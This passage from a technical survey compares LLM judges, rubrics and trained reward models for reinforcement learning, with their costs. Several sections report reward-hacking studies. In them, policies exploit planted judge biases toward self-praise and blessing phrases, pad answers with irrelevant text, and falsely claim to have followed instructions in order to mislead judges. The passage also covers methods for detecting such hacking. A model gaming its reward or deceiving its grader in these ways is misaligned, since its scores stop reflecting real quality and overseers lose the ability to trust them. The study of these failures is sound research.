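In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody knows an answer's true quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

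$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon,$$

where $B$ is the bonus the judge gives to features it happens to like and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Hacking means that the average of $B$ rises during training while true quality stays flat or falls. To make $B$ visible, they planted it. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against the rubric, a second checked for a chosen feature, and the reward was

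$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

with $b = 1$ if the feature was present and 0 if not. If clean scores run from 0 to 1, a mediocre answer worth 0.6 earns 1.1 with the feature, more than a perfect answer without it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four planted preferences, for particular words, a particular format, blessing phrases and self-praise. They did one run per preference on HealthBench and one on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. Six of the eight runs ended in hacking. They counted hacking as having started at the step where both the bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

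| Dataset | Planted preference | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so a value below 1 means that the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers. Within each dataset, the policy discovered a bias sooner when its odds ratio was higher. GRPO reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, so a feature that is already common in good answers can spread along with them. There were only six runs, but the order held when the researchers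 changed the size of the bonus.

Hacking spread faster afterward when the policy could easily produce the feature. In five runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. It rose more slowly for the required format, which Qwen3-4B managed only 66% of the time even when told to use it. No hacking occurred with blessing phrases planted in VerInstruct or with the format planted in HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely wrote these features in those two runs, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exposure determines which loophole a policy finds.

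The hacking lowered scores on HealthBench and IFBench, a test of following instructions. Clean training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a judge that favored self-praise lowered it to 36.1. For the VerInstruct policies, clean training raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the biased judge lowered it to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, some hacked policies' scores did not fall, perhaps because its judge rewarded the same features.

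### Detecting hacking from the training run

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs. It has access to each prompt, rubric, answer and total score, but not the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones to identify a suspected change, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows down the step at which it began to rise sharply. The best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs, and most of that error came from the slow-growing format bias. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model it used. Simple monitors that read the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

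Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write them with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

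### A sound judge with an incomplete rubric

A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. For the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare the final answers with the starting model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

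About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on criteria for being correct or avoiding something. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

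This evidence is correlational, and the judgments without rubrics also came from language models. But the imbalance is hard to avoid, because it is much easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could go wrong. Asking rubric writers for likely mistakes in advance may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the policy's score stayed at 37.2%.

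### Rewriting the rubric during training

If nobody can predict the policy's mistakes, a developer can watch for them and add criteria as new mistakes appear. With a direct reward, adding a criterion only requires editing the judge's prompt.

Rezaei and colleagues started from rubrics written by people. At each step, o3-mini compared eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier one, looked for differences that the rubric didn't cover, and turned them into about eight new criteria. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the answers against the longer rubric. The researchers prove that the error in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding criteria brings training closer to the true goal, assuming the new criteria are among the right ones. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, the method improved results by up to 8% over fixed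 rubrics on a mix of public benchmarks and their own test questions.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) used rubrics that changed during training to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long, cited reports. GPT-4.1 read each group of answers and wrote positive criteria for useful findings and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. To keep the list short, the system dropped any criterion on which all answers scored the same and kept those on which they differed most. Reinforcement learning raised the average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. That gain comes from reinforcement learning as a whole, so it doesn't show how much changing the rubrics contributed.

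In an independent comparison, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B three times with Gunjal and colleagues' fixed rubrics and three times with DR Tulu's changing rubrics, and found no benefit.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Fixed rubrics | Changing rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentQA (intentions) | 55.25 | 55.60 | 56.31 |
| MOSEI (sentiment) | 64.86 | 65.03 | 65.19 |
| UR-FUNNY (humor) | 63.11 | 64.72 | 64.52 |
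| PrefEval (user preferences) | 44.72 | 56.45 | 56.12 |

The first three tasks call for short answers, which limit the new behaviors a policy can learn. Long reports allow many more, so the result may not apply to them. But PrefEval includes free-form answers, and changing the rubrics made no difference there either.

Ong and colleagues' own tests did need updating. In single runs, their method scored 77.77 on PrefEval when it wrote new tests for each new set of answers, but only 46.57 when it kept the original tests. On MOSEI, where the possible answers never change, it scored 71.73 with new tests and 69.40 with the original ones. Their tests distinguish between particular answers, so they become useless once the policy stops giving those answers. A rubric that describes a good answer in general stays useful for longer.

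A cheaper option is to keep the rubric but vary which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't raise the score every time. They used the same selection for all answers to a prompt to keep the scores comparable. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold standard.

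On scientific questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold-standard score peaked near step 200 and had fallen by 21.5 points at step 600. With half the criteria dropped at each step, it fell by 16.4 points. Dropping criteria raised the average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, but only from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a requirement appears three times and each copy has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped in only one step in eight. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further.

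Dropout slowed the hacking but didn't stop it. The ordinary scientific run peaked at 67.5%, 10 points above the late average with dropout, so stopping at its peak would have helped more than changing the reward. Finding that peak required occasional checks by a gold-standard judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins, which a developer could combine with dropout or early stopping.

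## What model developers report doing

In 2022, Anthropic trained a reward model on a judge's labels. The Chinese developers who published detailed recipes in 2025 and 2026 mostly run a judge on each answer during reinforcement learning, and several train that judge first. Their reports show what was practical at a larger scale than any academic experiment, but they contain very few comparisons between rewards.

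### Constitutional AI as a recipe

Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests. They had it answer such requests, criticize each answer against a written principle, and rewrite the answer. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model generated the answer pairs for the judge and was also the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

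For each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, the judge compared one pair of responses using one of 16 principles chosen at random. One principle, for example, was to pick the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues trained the reward model, which they call a preference model, to match the judge's normalized probabilities for the two responses. They also trained it on 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful response. The judge therefore supplied about 57% of the labels, including all the harmlessness labels.

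A developer can easily train one reward model on human labels for helpfulness and a judge's labels for harmlessness, and the model then returns a single score for both. A developer who uses a prompted judge as the reward can't fit 135,000 human comparisons into the prompt, so they would have to add a separate reward for helpfulness or rely on the judge for that too.

Prompted judges were also weaker in 2022. On 438 test comparisons, they performed slightly worse than preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Bai and colleagues expected judges with more than 52 billion parameters to catch up. Reinforcement learning used about 1.28 million prompts, seven times as many as the judge had labelled.

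Crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the test conditions favored the new recipe. The older human labels came from a period when workers tended to reward evasive answers, while the workers who tested the policies were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. The policies also started from different models. The recipe clearly worked, but the result doesn't show that a judge's labels are better than people's. Bai and colleagues did not try using the judge directly as the reward.

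With too much training, the policy became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to its answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and thought the answers improved. They also found that using all 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one. They gave no figures for either change.

In *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, Anthropic left one obvious improvement for later: continuing to update the reward model with labels on the policy's latest answers. Anthropic had already found this valuable with human labels, and noted that a judge would fully automate it.

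### A safety judge that reads the specification

OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, December 2024) uses a judge's scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, without training a separate reward model on them. The judge receives the company's written safety specification and scores the policy's answers.

OpenAI's judge receives the written rules every time it scores a response, unlike the reward model in Anthropic's recipe. If the specification treats two similar requests differently, the judge can refer to the distinction in the text, whereas a reward model would have to learn it from labelled examples. This is a plausible advantage for long, detailed safety policies, but comparing the two papers can't confirm it, because they are two years apart and used different models and tests.

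### Open recipes from 2024 to 2026

Three Chinese developers have described their rewards in enough detail to compare. Alibaba does so in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025); Moonshot AI in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026); and DeepSeek in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

All three use rules where software can check the result. The table covers the rewards that come from models.

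| Model | Kind of task | Source of the reward | What it sees besides the prompt and answer | Updates during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Questions with a known answer in free form | Reward model trained from DeepSeek-V3's own fine-tuned versions | Reference answer | None described |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Creative writing and other open questions | Same | Nothing | None described |
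| Qwen3 | Tasks with a reference answer | Prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Reference answer | None described |
| Qwen3 | Open-ended requests | Reward model trained on human preferences | Nothing | None described |
| Kimi K2 | Creative writing, open-ended questions | Kimi K2 itself, trained to judge | Rubrics and competing answers | Continuous |
| Kimi K2 | Complex instructions | Language model judge, with code for checkable parts | Not specified | None described |
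| Kimi K2 | Claims supported by the context | Separate trained judge | The context | None described |
| Kimi K2.5 | Chat, coding, search, making documents and other artifacts | Generative reward models | Several alternative rubrics | None described |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General tasks | Generative reward model | A rubric for each prompt | None described |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Tasks that are hard to verify | DeepSeek-V4 itself, trained to judge | Rubrics | Continuous |

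The Qwen team used both a prompted judge and a conventional reward model in Qwen3's general training stage, which covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. When a reference answer existed, they used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the previous generation, to score the response against it. They chose this over rules because rules can reject a correct answer for its format. For requests without a reference answer, they used a reward model trained on human preferences, which they say handled a broader range of questions and made the policy more engaging and helpful.

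That division makes sense, because a policy has fewer ways to exploit a judge that can check answers against a reference. Style and engagement have no reference answer, and the developer wants to match human preferences. The reward model learned from those preferences, so Qwen3's recipe doesn't include a reward distilled from a judge.

Moonshot used different judges for different risks when training Kimi K2. For complex instructions, it used code to check requirements such as length and a language model to judge requirements that needed interpretation. It also checked for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Liu and colleagues' policies later misled gpt-oss-120b with similar claims. To keep answers faithful to their context, Moonshot trained a separate judge to find sentences that made unsupported factual claims. Moonshot doesn't say in its report where that judge's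 training labels came from, so the judge could have been trained to imitate a larger one.

By the time of Kimi K2.5, Moonshot was also using judges on tasks that software could partly check. A coding agent could earn one reward for verified results and another from a generative reward model, which assessed qualities such as helpfulness, the right level of detail and how a finished artifact looked. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics to make the reward harder to exploit, an approach similar to rubric dropout and to Bai and colleagues' random choice among 16 principles.

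DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in one stage of reinforcement learning. Like OLMo 3's developers, DeepSeek left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### A policy that judges its own answers

Moonshot and DeepSeek both later used the policy as its own judge. Moonshot prepared Kimi K2 for this by fine-tuning it on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several answers to each prompt, then acted as a critic and ranked them by comparing pairs. The critic used three sets of rubrics, which covered the assistant's basic values, known forms of reward hacking, and particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot could make a criterion mandatory, but otherwise let the critic weigh the rubrics against its own judgment.

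Moonshot kept training the critic during the run. It updated the critic on the policy's latest answers to problems with checkable results, so that the critic's verdicts on those answers would match the checked results. These updates keep the critic current as the policy changes, and they can also correct the critic's own errors.

They can do so only on checkable problems, though. Moonshot argues that a critic that gets better at judging mathematics and code will also get better at judging essays. That may be true of reading carefully and spotting logical errors, but it is harder to see how a critic would learn from math problems that a polished story is dull. Moonshot credits the whole system with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want, but its account of the critic includes no comparison run without the updates.

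DeepSeek-V4's developers used reinforcement learning to train the same network to answer and to evaluate answers, with data built around rubrics and a small, varied set of human annotations. They report "highly robust scoring" and superior performance, but give no figures for either in their description of the method.

When the policy and the judge share weights, the judge improves whenever the policy does, but both are likely to have the same blind spots. A policy that has learned a false claim as fact will probably accept that claim when judging. Human annotations and checkable problems can expose some of these errors, but neither report measures how many remain.

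Moonshot and DeepSeek combine parts of both methods. They query a judge on the policy's fresh answers, as in the direct method, but they train the judge first, as one trains a reward model. They report training it with preference data, checked results or human annotations, and do not describe training it to copy the verdicts of a larger prompted judge. None of the five reports from 2025 and 2026 describes a distilled reward like the one in Constitutional AI.

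### The few comparisons developers report

Developers mostly just describe the rewards they use. Some report ablations, which are runs that change one part of the recipe and keep the rest, but these usually don't compare using the judge directly with training a reward model on its labels.

*MaskSearch* (2025), which describes a way of training models to search for information, compared three rewards. One measured how many of the words in the correct answer appeared in the response, and the policy learned to pad its responses with irrelevant text. A penalty shortened the responses, but the policy then used them to list many possible answers. A reward from a model outscored the other two by 34.71 and 19.48, and the developers adopted it. A model also graded the final results, which may have favored the policy trained on a model's verdicts. Still, the padding and lists were real failures, and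 they show why developers don't use rules for everything.

*Echo-N1* (2025) reports an ablation with a conventional reward model, WorldPM, on empathetic conversation. When WorldPM's raw score was the reward, reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples. In another run, the reward was WorldPM's estimated probability that the answer was better than a good reference answer, and hacking began after about 4,000 samples.

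The developers attribute the delay to the reference answer, but the change from raw scores to probabilities could also explain it, because a probability can't exceed 1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores 4 points above the reference has a 98% chance of being better, and one that scores 6 points above has a 99.8% chance. Exploiting the reward model for those two extra points therefore raises the reward by less than 0.02. A run with capped raw scores and no reference answer would separate the two explanations.

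The research paper *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a comparison closer to the choice between a prompted judge and a trained reward model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on everyday requests with each of three rewards.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 63.1 | 22.4 | 33.3 |
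| Athene reward model, 8B | 70.9 | 25.4 | 57.9 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 68.6 | 26.4 | 50.9 |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 32.7 | 61.9 |

The prompted judge produced the best policy on all three measures, with its clearest lead on hard prompts. But neither reward model was trained on Qwen3-8B's verdicts, so the result doesn't show how much performance is lost by training a reward model to copy that judge. Language models also grade both benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues found that a policy can raise its Arena-Hard score by deceiving the grader. The table is useful mainly because none of the Qwen3, Kimi or DeepSeek reports compares a prompted judge with a trained reward model while holding everything else equal.

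### What can be inferred from practice

The reports show that running a judge throughout training is practical for very large models, not just in small experiments. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers trained it for thousands of reinforcement learning steps with a generative reward model as one of the rewards, and they spent more than 10% of the pretraining cost on post-training. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, judged its own answers. A developer with less computing power may not be able to do the same.

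It is much harder to tell from these models which reward is better. DeepSeek-V4's largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with 671 billion for V3.2, and its developers also changed the architecture, training data and judge. Before any reinforcement learning, it scored 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 28.3 for V3.2. If V4 gives better answers, most of the improvement could come from changes other than the reward.

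The reward may also affect the finished model only indirectly. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialist models, then replaced V3.2's combined stage with on-policy distillation. In this method, a model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities its teachers would assign to each token. The Qwen team trained its smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, from larger ones in a similar way, using a tenth of the GPU hours of the full four-stage process. The rewards influenced these models through their teachers, so the models' quality is even weaker evidence about the rewards.

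DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models from V4 because training one "necessitates extensive human annotation". This is a good argument against training a reward model on human preferences, but it doesn't apply to training one on a judge's labels, which is the alternative considered here. DeepSeek may have had other reasons to reject that alternative, such as staleness or poor accuracy on difficult tasks, but it doesn't give any.

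Agreement among developers is also weak evidence, because they read one another's papers, face similar engineering problems and rarely publish the designs they abandoned. Rubrics and generative reward models may have spread because they produced better policies, or because developers that already serve a strong language model find it convenient to use it as the judge.

The open recipes also may not represent the frontier. The leading American laboratories disclose little about how they reward their current models. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek put the model "3 to 6 months behind" the best models when it released V4 in April 2026, and ChinaTalk's writers thought the gap was larger. Moonshot has since followed K2.5 with *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

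DeepSeek could run the missing comparison between the two methods without repeating all of its training, because it trains specialists separately before combining them. It could train the same writing specialist twice, once on the judge's scores and once on the scores of a reward model trained on that judge's verdicts.

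## What each method costs

The cost of each method depends on how often training calls the judge, how much compute each call uses, and how much work people put into building and checking the system.

### Counting the calls

If the policy writes eight answers to each of 128 prompts per step, a training run of 1,000 steps produces 1,024,000 answers. In this example, the judge labels 100,000 stored pairs to train the distilled reward model.

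| Use of the judge | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| Labels 100,000 stored pairs in both orders, once | 200,000 |
| Compares one fresh pair per prompt in both orders (online preferences) | 256,000 |
| Scores every fresh answer alone | 1,024,000 |
| Compares all 28 pairs in every group of eight, in both orders | 7,168,000 |

Scoring every answer takes 1,024 calls per step, so the direct reward overtakes the distilled one after about 195 steps. Reusing the reward model and retraining it both move that point. If a developer labels $N$ pairs, repeats the labelling $k$ times on new pairs, and uses the results in $R$ training runs with $B$ answers per step, the two methods need equally many judge calls when each run lasts

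$$S = \frac{2N(1+k)}{B\,R}$$

steps. With ten runs and no retraining, the break-even point falls to about 20 steps per run. With one run and four retrainings, it rises to about 977 steps, so the distilled reward saves almost nothing over 1,000 steps, and a fifth retraining makes it the more expensive method. Smaller updates help. If each retraining adds only 20,000 pairs, the developer can retrain 20 times before reaching a million calls.

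Labels on one policy's latest answers keep the reward model accurate for that policy but may be less useful for the next one, so a developer can't get the full benefit of both fresh labels and reuse.

Rubrics and voting multiply the number of judge calls a direct reward needs. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so asking about each criterion separately would take about 7.7 million calls in this example. Judging every answer eight times, as Kenton and colleagues did, would take 8.2 million.

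### What one call costs

The distilled method also has to score all 1,024,000 answers. But a conventional reward model only reads each answer, while a reasoning judge also writes hundreds of tokens. *Think Twice* (2025) reports how long several models took per item on two Nvidia H100 GPUs.

| Model | Seconds per item |
|---|---|
| Conventional reward model, 7B | 0.015 |
| Conventional reward model, 70B | 0.25 |
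| Reasoning reward model, 7B | 5.1 |
| Reasoning reward model, 32B | 10.3 |
| Reasoning reward model with two rounds of reasoning, 8B | 9.5 |
| Reasoning reward model with two rounds of reasoning, 14B | 15.9 |

At 7 billion parameters, reasoning made scoring 340 times slower. Scoring the example's million answers one at a time would take about four hours with the conventional model and 60 days with the reasoning model. Real systems judge many answers at once, which greatly shortens both times, but the extra tokens still use computing power. Writing a rubric before judging adds more time. In *C2* (2026), two reasoning reward models took 1.6 and 2.0 seconds per example on one A100 GPU, and versions that first wrote a rubric took 3.6 and 4.8 seconds.

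Shorter reasoning takes less compute, though it made Liu and colleagues' small judges agree less with the large one. At their three average lengths of 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict, judging about a million answers would take about 44 million, 205 million and 1 billion tokens of reasoning.

Developers who use another company's model pay by the token. Lee and colleagues estimated in September 2023 that labelling one pair of summaries cost about $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with human labellers. The GPT-4 estimate covered two calls, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of reasoning. At that price, labelling 100,000 pairs with GPT-4 would have cost about $6,000.

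More recent prices are much lower. *How2Everything* (2026), a project on step-by-step instructions, reports that judging 7,000 answers with GPT-5 cost around $15, or about a fifth of a cent each. At that rate, the million answers in the example would cost about $2,200. These answers were short, averaging perhaps a hundred tokens. Judging long records of an AI agent operating a computer costs far more. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for such records, reports that judging its test set once costs about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. Its developers concluded that the best judges were too expensive for the millions of calls in a reinforcement learning run, so they trained an open reward model instead.

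On the full *OSReward* test, one judge cost 42 times less than another and was only about three points less accurate. On the hard part of the test, however, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time, while the best judge costing under $3 was right 57.0% of the time. An average over mostly easy cases can therefore hide how much less accurate a cheap judge is on hard ones.

### One-token verdicts

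A judge doesn't have to write anything. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, the prompt asks whether a solution is correct and demands only "Yes" or "No". The training code reads the probabilities of those two tokens and computes

$$r = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a setting that makes the reward more or less sharp. Scores below a chosen threshold become 0. With $\tau = 1$, the reward is simply the share of "Yes" in the two probabilities, so 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give 0.75. Lee and colleagues' expected score uses the same shortcut with ten possible scores instead of two words.

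The researchers measured how long several rewards took to score solutions to 200 grade-school math problems, using one GPU. They also checked how often each reward scored a correct solution above an incorrect one.

| Reward | Seconds | Correct solution scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one-token verdict | 49 | 88.0% |
| Trained reward model, 6.7B | 56 | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, score from 1 to 10 against a fixed rubric | 152 | 74.5% |
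| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning and a score from 1 to 10, with a reference solution | 360 | 86.5% |

The one-token verdict was seven times faster than the written one and about as accurate, even though only the written one came with a reference solution. On 78 harder competition problems, a 9-billion-parameter judge took 34 seconds with one-token verdicts and 153 seconds with written reasoning, and was right about 95% of the time with both.

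A judge that gives a one-token verdict and a reward model of similar size each read the solution once, so they use nearly the same compute. If a one-token verdict is good enough, training a reward model on the judge's labels reduces the compute per answer only when the reward model is smaller than the judge.

Whether a judge's one-token reward is good enough depends on the task. On open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer, Liu and colleagues' policies exploited every judge that gave its score without reasoning. Math problems do have one correct answer, but training on the one-token reward alone still made one of two small policies collapse on SVAMP, a set of word problems. The trained reward model made both collapse. Mixing in problems with known answers prevented this.

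### Hardware and time in full training runs

Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight A100 GPUs each to train the policy, and another four to run the reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or six minutes per step. The judge therefore used 3,840 GPU-hours per run, even though it was a small model trained to copy gpt-oss-120b. To limit compute, they used reasoning judges with at most 8 billion parameters, while judges without reasoning had up to 14 billion.

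Pairwise judging took roughly six times as long as scoring each answer separately on the same hardware. At that pace, 1,200 steps would take 30 days, and Liu and colleagues decided against larger pairwise experiments. The slowdown is close to the sevenfold increase in calls, from 8 to 56, when a judge compares every pair among eight answers in both orders.

Training the small judge took less compute than running it. The imitation stage took about 10 hours per pass through the data on eight A100s, and reasoning judges needed two or three passes. Reinforcement learning then took about 20 hours per 100 steps on 32 A100s, and results were best after 100 to 200 steps. The two stages total 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours, at most 40% of what the judge used in one policy run. A judge without reasoning needed only one or two passes of the imitation stage, or 80 to 160 GPU-hours.

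Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, measured how much a prompted judge slows each training step. At each step, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. The judge checked each answer against a rubric, one criterion at a time, and also gave it an overall score. The policy and the judge each had 16 H800 GPUs.

| Reward | Seconds per step | Increase |
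|---|---|---|
| Rules checked by software | 313 | |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after all answers are finished | 563 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, while the policy is still writing | 449 | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, while the policy is still writing | 337 | 7.7% |

A run of 800 steps, about the length of the main runs, would take 70 hours with rules alone, 75 with the fastest judge and 125 with the slowest arrangement. The fastest judge's 7.7% increase counts only waiting time. The judge also needed its own GPUs, and if they served only one run, the GPU time per step would more than double. The faster judge was less accurate, scoring 78.1 on RewardBench 2 with the full reward system, compared with 85.1 for the slower one.

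Weng and colleagues made a smaller saving by turning off the judge's reasoning for the least important criteria. In preliminary trials, this did not noticeably change the quality of the reward.

### Judging while the policy writes

The third and fourth rows of that table rely on asynchronous scoring, in which the judge starts on finished answers while the policy writes the rest. Suppose a step has $K$ batches of answers, and each takes $t_g$ seconds to write and $t_r$ seconds to judge. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which trains image generators with a reasoning reward model, calculates that overlapping the two saves

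$$(K-1)\min(t_g, t_r)$$

seconds under ideal conditions. With many small batches, the total time approaches that of the slower stage, as *RM-R1* (2025) also points out. In Weng and colleagues' runs, writing took 156 seconds and judging 247, so perfect overlap would have cut the total from 403 seconds to 247. In practice it fell to 291.

Asynchronous scoring can slow training when the number of GPUs is fixed, because GPUs reserved for the judge are unavailable to the policy. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that training systems often reserve a fixed fraction of GPUs for the judge, such as a quarter, and recommends letting the judge and policy share GPUs instead. In *StageBreaker* (2026), a study of training video generators, GPUs dedicated to the reward were busy for only 36% of each step, and asynchronous scoring slowed training by 20–29%. Weng and colleagues avoided this problem by adding GPUs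 for the judge.

A simpler way to save compute is to process the judge's instructions only once, since they are the same in every call. *Think Before You Score* describes a server that does this and stores the result for later calls. This helps most when the instructions are long and the answers are short.

### Building and maintaining a reward model

Labelling, training and checking a reward model take work that a prompted judge doesn't need. Recent prices give a rough idea of the cost. If each labelling call cost as much as GPT-5's calls in *How2Everything*, labelling 100,000 pairs in both orders would cost about $430, or somewhat more because each call includes two answers. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the computing cost of training an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge at $210 to $690, for 11 to 29 hours on eight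 H100s. A conventional reward model should cost less to train. Scoring a million answers with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, at the speed *Think Twice* measured, would add about $25.

The distilled reward would cost roughly $700 to $1,100 for the first run, compared with $2,200 for using GPT-5 directly. A few days of an engineer's time could easily cost more than the difference. However, each later run that reuses the reward model would cost $25 instead of $2,200, and the gap widens with longer answers or a more expensive judge.

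Cheaper labels would make little difference here. The small programs in *Codifying the Judge* labelled pairs for about a fiftieth of GPT-4's fees, but at recent prices, a developer could save at most about $430 on labels in this example.

Checking a judge against people can cost far more than the judge's labels. For *How2Everything*, GPT-5 labelled 73,000 answers for about $160 at the quoted rate, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on those labels to use as the reward. They paid three people $3,600 to label 200 examples for validation. In early trials, annotators had agreed so little that the researchers had to rewrite the instructions and select annotators with a test. A developer who uses GPT-5 directly also needs this check to find out whether the judge is any good. Training a reward model adds a second check, which compares that model with the judge. This needs no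 new human labels but has to be repeated after every retraining.

Using a judge directly as the reward can also take a lot of compute before training, especially with rubrics. Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write a rubric for each of about 13,000 prompts. In a separate test, GPT-5 wrote rubrics for 1,865 prompts in about 10 minutes through OpenAI's service, while an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters took six hours on 16 H800s. Writing all 13,000 rubrics with the open-weight model would therefore have taken about 670 GPU-hours, as much as training the policy that used the fewest GPU-hours. They could reuse the rubrics in later runs, just as a developer can reuse a reward model.

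## Designs that combine a cheap reward model with an expensive judge

A developer who can't afford to have a strong judge score every answer can use a reward model for most of them and the judge for the rest. The hard part is deciding which answers need the judge.

### Sending uncertain pairs to the judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B to predict the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. The model also estimates how unfamiliar the pair is. If the pair resembles those in its training data, the policy learns from the predicted difference. Otherwise, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, compares the two answers, and its judgment replaces the prediction.

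They used pairs because it is hard to define the uncertainty of a score for a single answer. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much their scores differ. But the Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores, so one model could score every answer five points higher than another equally good model and still rank the answers identically. This offset cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards.

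A predicted difference near zero isn't a good reason to call the judge either. The two answers may simply be about equally good, and then a better judge has little to add. Xu and colleagues wanted to catch pairs unlike anything the reward model had learned from. They describe each pair by a list of features $\phi$, computed from the model's last layer, and calculate

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}.$$

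The matrix $\Sigma$ summarizes the training pairs. The product $\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$ is small when many training pairs had similar features and grows as a pair gets further from them, so $u$ is close to 1 for familiar pairs and larger for unfamiliar ones. The constant $\lambda$ sets how fast $u$ grows. A pair goes to the judge when $u$ exceeds a threshold, such as 1.3.

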